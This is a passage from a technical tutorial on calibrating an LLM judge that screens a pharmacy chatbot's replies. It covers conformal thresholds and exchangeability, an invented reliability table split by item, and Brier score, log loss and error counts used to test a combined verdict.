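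Suppose the pharmacy has 999 calibration replies, 200 new replies and a limit of 5%. To approve 100 of the new replies, it needs q to be at most 0.05 × 100 / 200 = 0.025 for each. At most 24 non-compliant calibration replies can then score as high as the lowest approved reply. That is about 2.4% of the calibration set, so the pharmacy should expect to wrongly approve about five of the 200 new replies, which is the 5% limit for 100 approvals.

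The score can be a product, a minimum or a fitted combiner, as long as the pharmacy finalizes it before using the calibration replies. A poorly chosen score leads to fewer approvals, but the limit still holds.

The guarantee requires *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the calibration replies and the new reply is equally likely. This fails if the chatbot changes, if customers start asking about new medicines, or if the pharmacy calibrates on replies it picked because they looked suspicious. Bista and colleagues show that the error rate of their version is at most α + ε if the distributions of calibration and new cases differ by ε in total variation. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Gui and colleagues' proof also assumes that no two scores are equal, which a team can ensure by adding a little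 random noise.

The limit holds on average, so the error rate in one batch can exceed it. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a stricter goal of keeping the error rate among the judge's verdicts below the limit with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%. Cases that remain uncertain go to a person.

An average error rate can also hide differences between kinds of reply. A pharmacy with 5% wrong approvals overall might have 1% on questions about opening hours and 20% on questions about doses. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) addresses this with a threshold that depends on features of the prompt. A simpler option, if the pharmacy has enough labelled replies to dosing questions, is to calibrate a separate threshold for them.

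### Testing a combined verdict

To test a combined verdict, the pharmacy needs labelled replies that it did not use to write items, fit maps or choose thresholds. They should be a random sample of real replies. If reviewers labelled a larger share of the suspicious ones, each of those must get less weight in the test.

The first step is a reliability table for the overall figure, split by how many items applied and by which item had the lowest probability. This invented table covers 400 replies with products close to 0.60:

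| Group | Replies | Average product | Share compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 400 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Fewer than five items apply | 160 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Five or more items apply | 240 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Item 3 (dose) is lowest | 90 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Item 5 (referral) is lowest | 200 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Another item is lowest | 110 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

Correcting by the top row would raise 0.60 to 0.70, which is 0.19 too high for replies where the dose is the main doubt. Those are also the replies where a wrong approval could do the most harm. The product is too low for replies with many applicable items. Positively correlated doubts could cause this, but so could a judge that is too strict.

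Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, defines predictions as calibrated on a chosen set of cases if they add up to the number of events that occur in that set. For the 90 replies with a doubtful dose, the products add up to 54, but only 46 replies comply. Höltgen argues that calibration helps with decisions when it holds on sets of cases that matter equally to the person deciding, so the pharmacy should check dosing replies separately from replies about opening hours.

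In a small group, the observed share can be misleading. With 90 replies and a true rate of 0.60, it would often be five points too high or too low by chance. Wide bins can also create false differences between groups. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that merging different scores into one bin exaggerates grouping loss, so the pharmacy should compare groups with similar average products.

The second step is to calculate the Brier score and log loss on all the replies. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. If a non-compliant reply scores 0.99 instead of 0.90, its squared error rises from 0.81 to 0.98, but its log loss doubles from 2.3 to 4.6. A product of exactly 0 on a compliant reply makes the log loss infinite, so the team has to set a floor such as 0.001.

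A combined score should at least beat the constant judge described earlier, which gives every case the overall compliance rate. If 90% of replies comply, beating it means a Brier score below 0.09 and a log loss below 0.33. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, isotonic regression reduced the judges' average bias to almost zero, but a constant achieved a similarly small error without using a judge.

The last step is to count errors at the threshold in use. Suppose 40 of another 400 replies are non-compliant, and the pharmacy approves 300 replies, six of them wrongly. Then 2% of approvals are wrong, and the pharmacy approves 15% of non-compliant replies and rejects 18% of compliant ones. With only six wrong approvals, the true share of approvals that are wrong could plausibly be from about 1% to 4%.

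The best method by these counts may differ from the best by Brier score, because an improvement far from the threshold changes no verdicts. Dey and colleagues likewise found that corrections that lowered the squared error did not always improve decisions about which answers to review.
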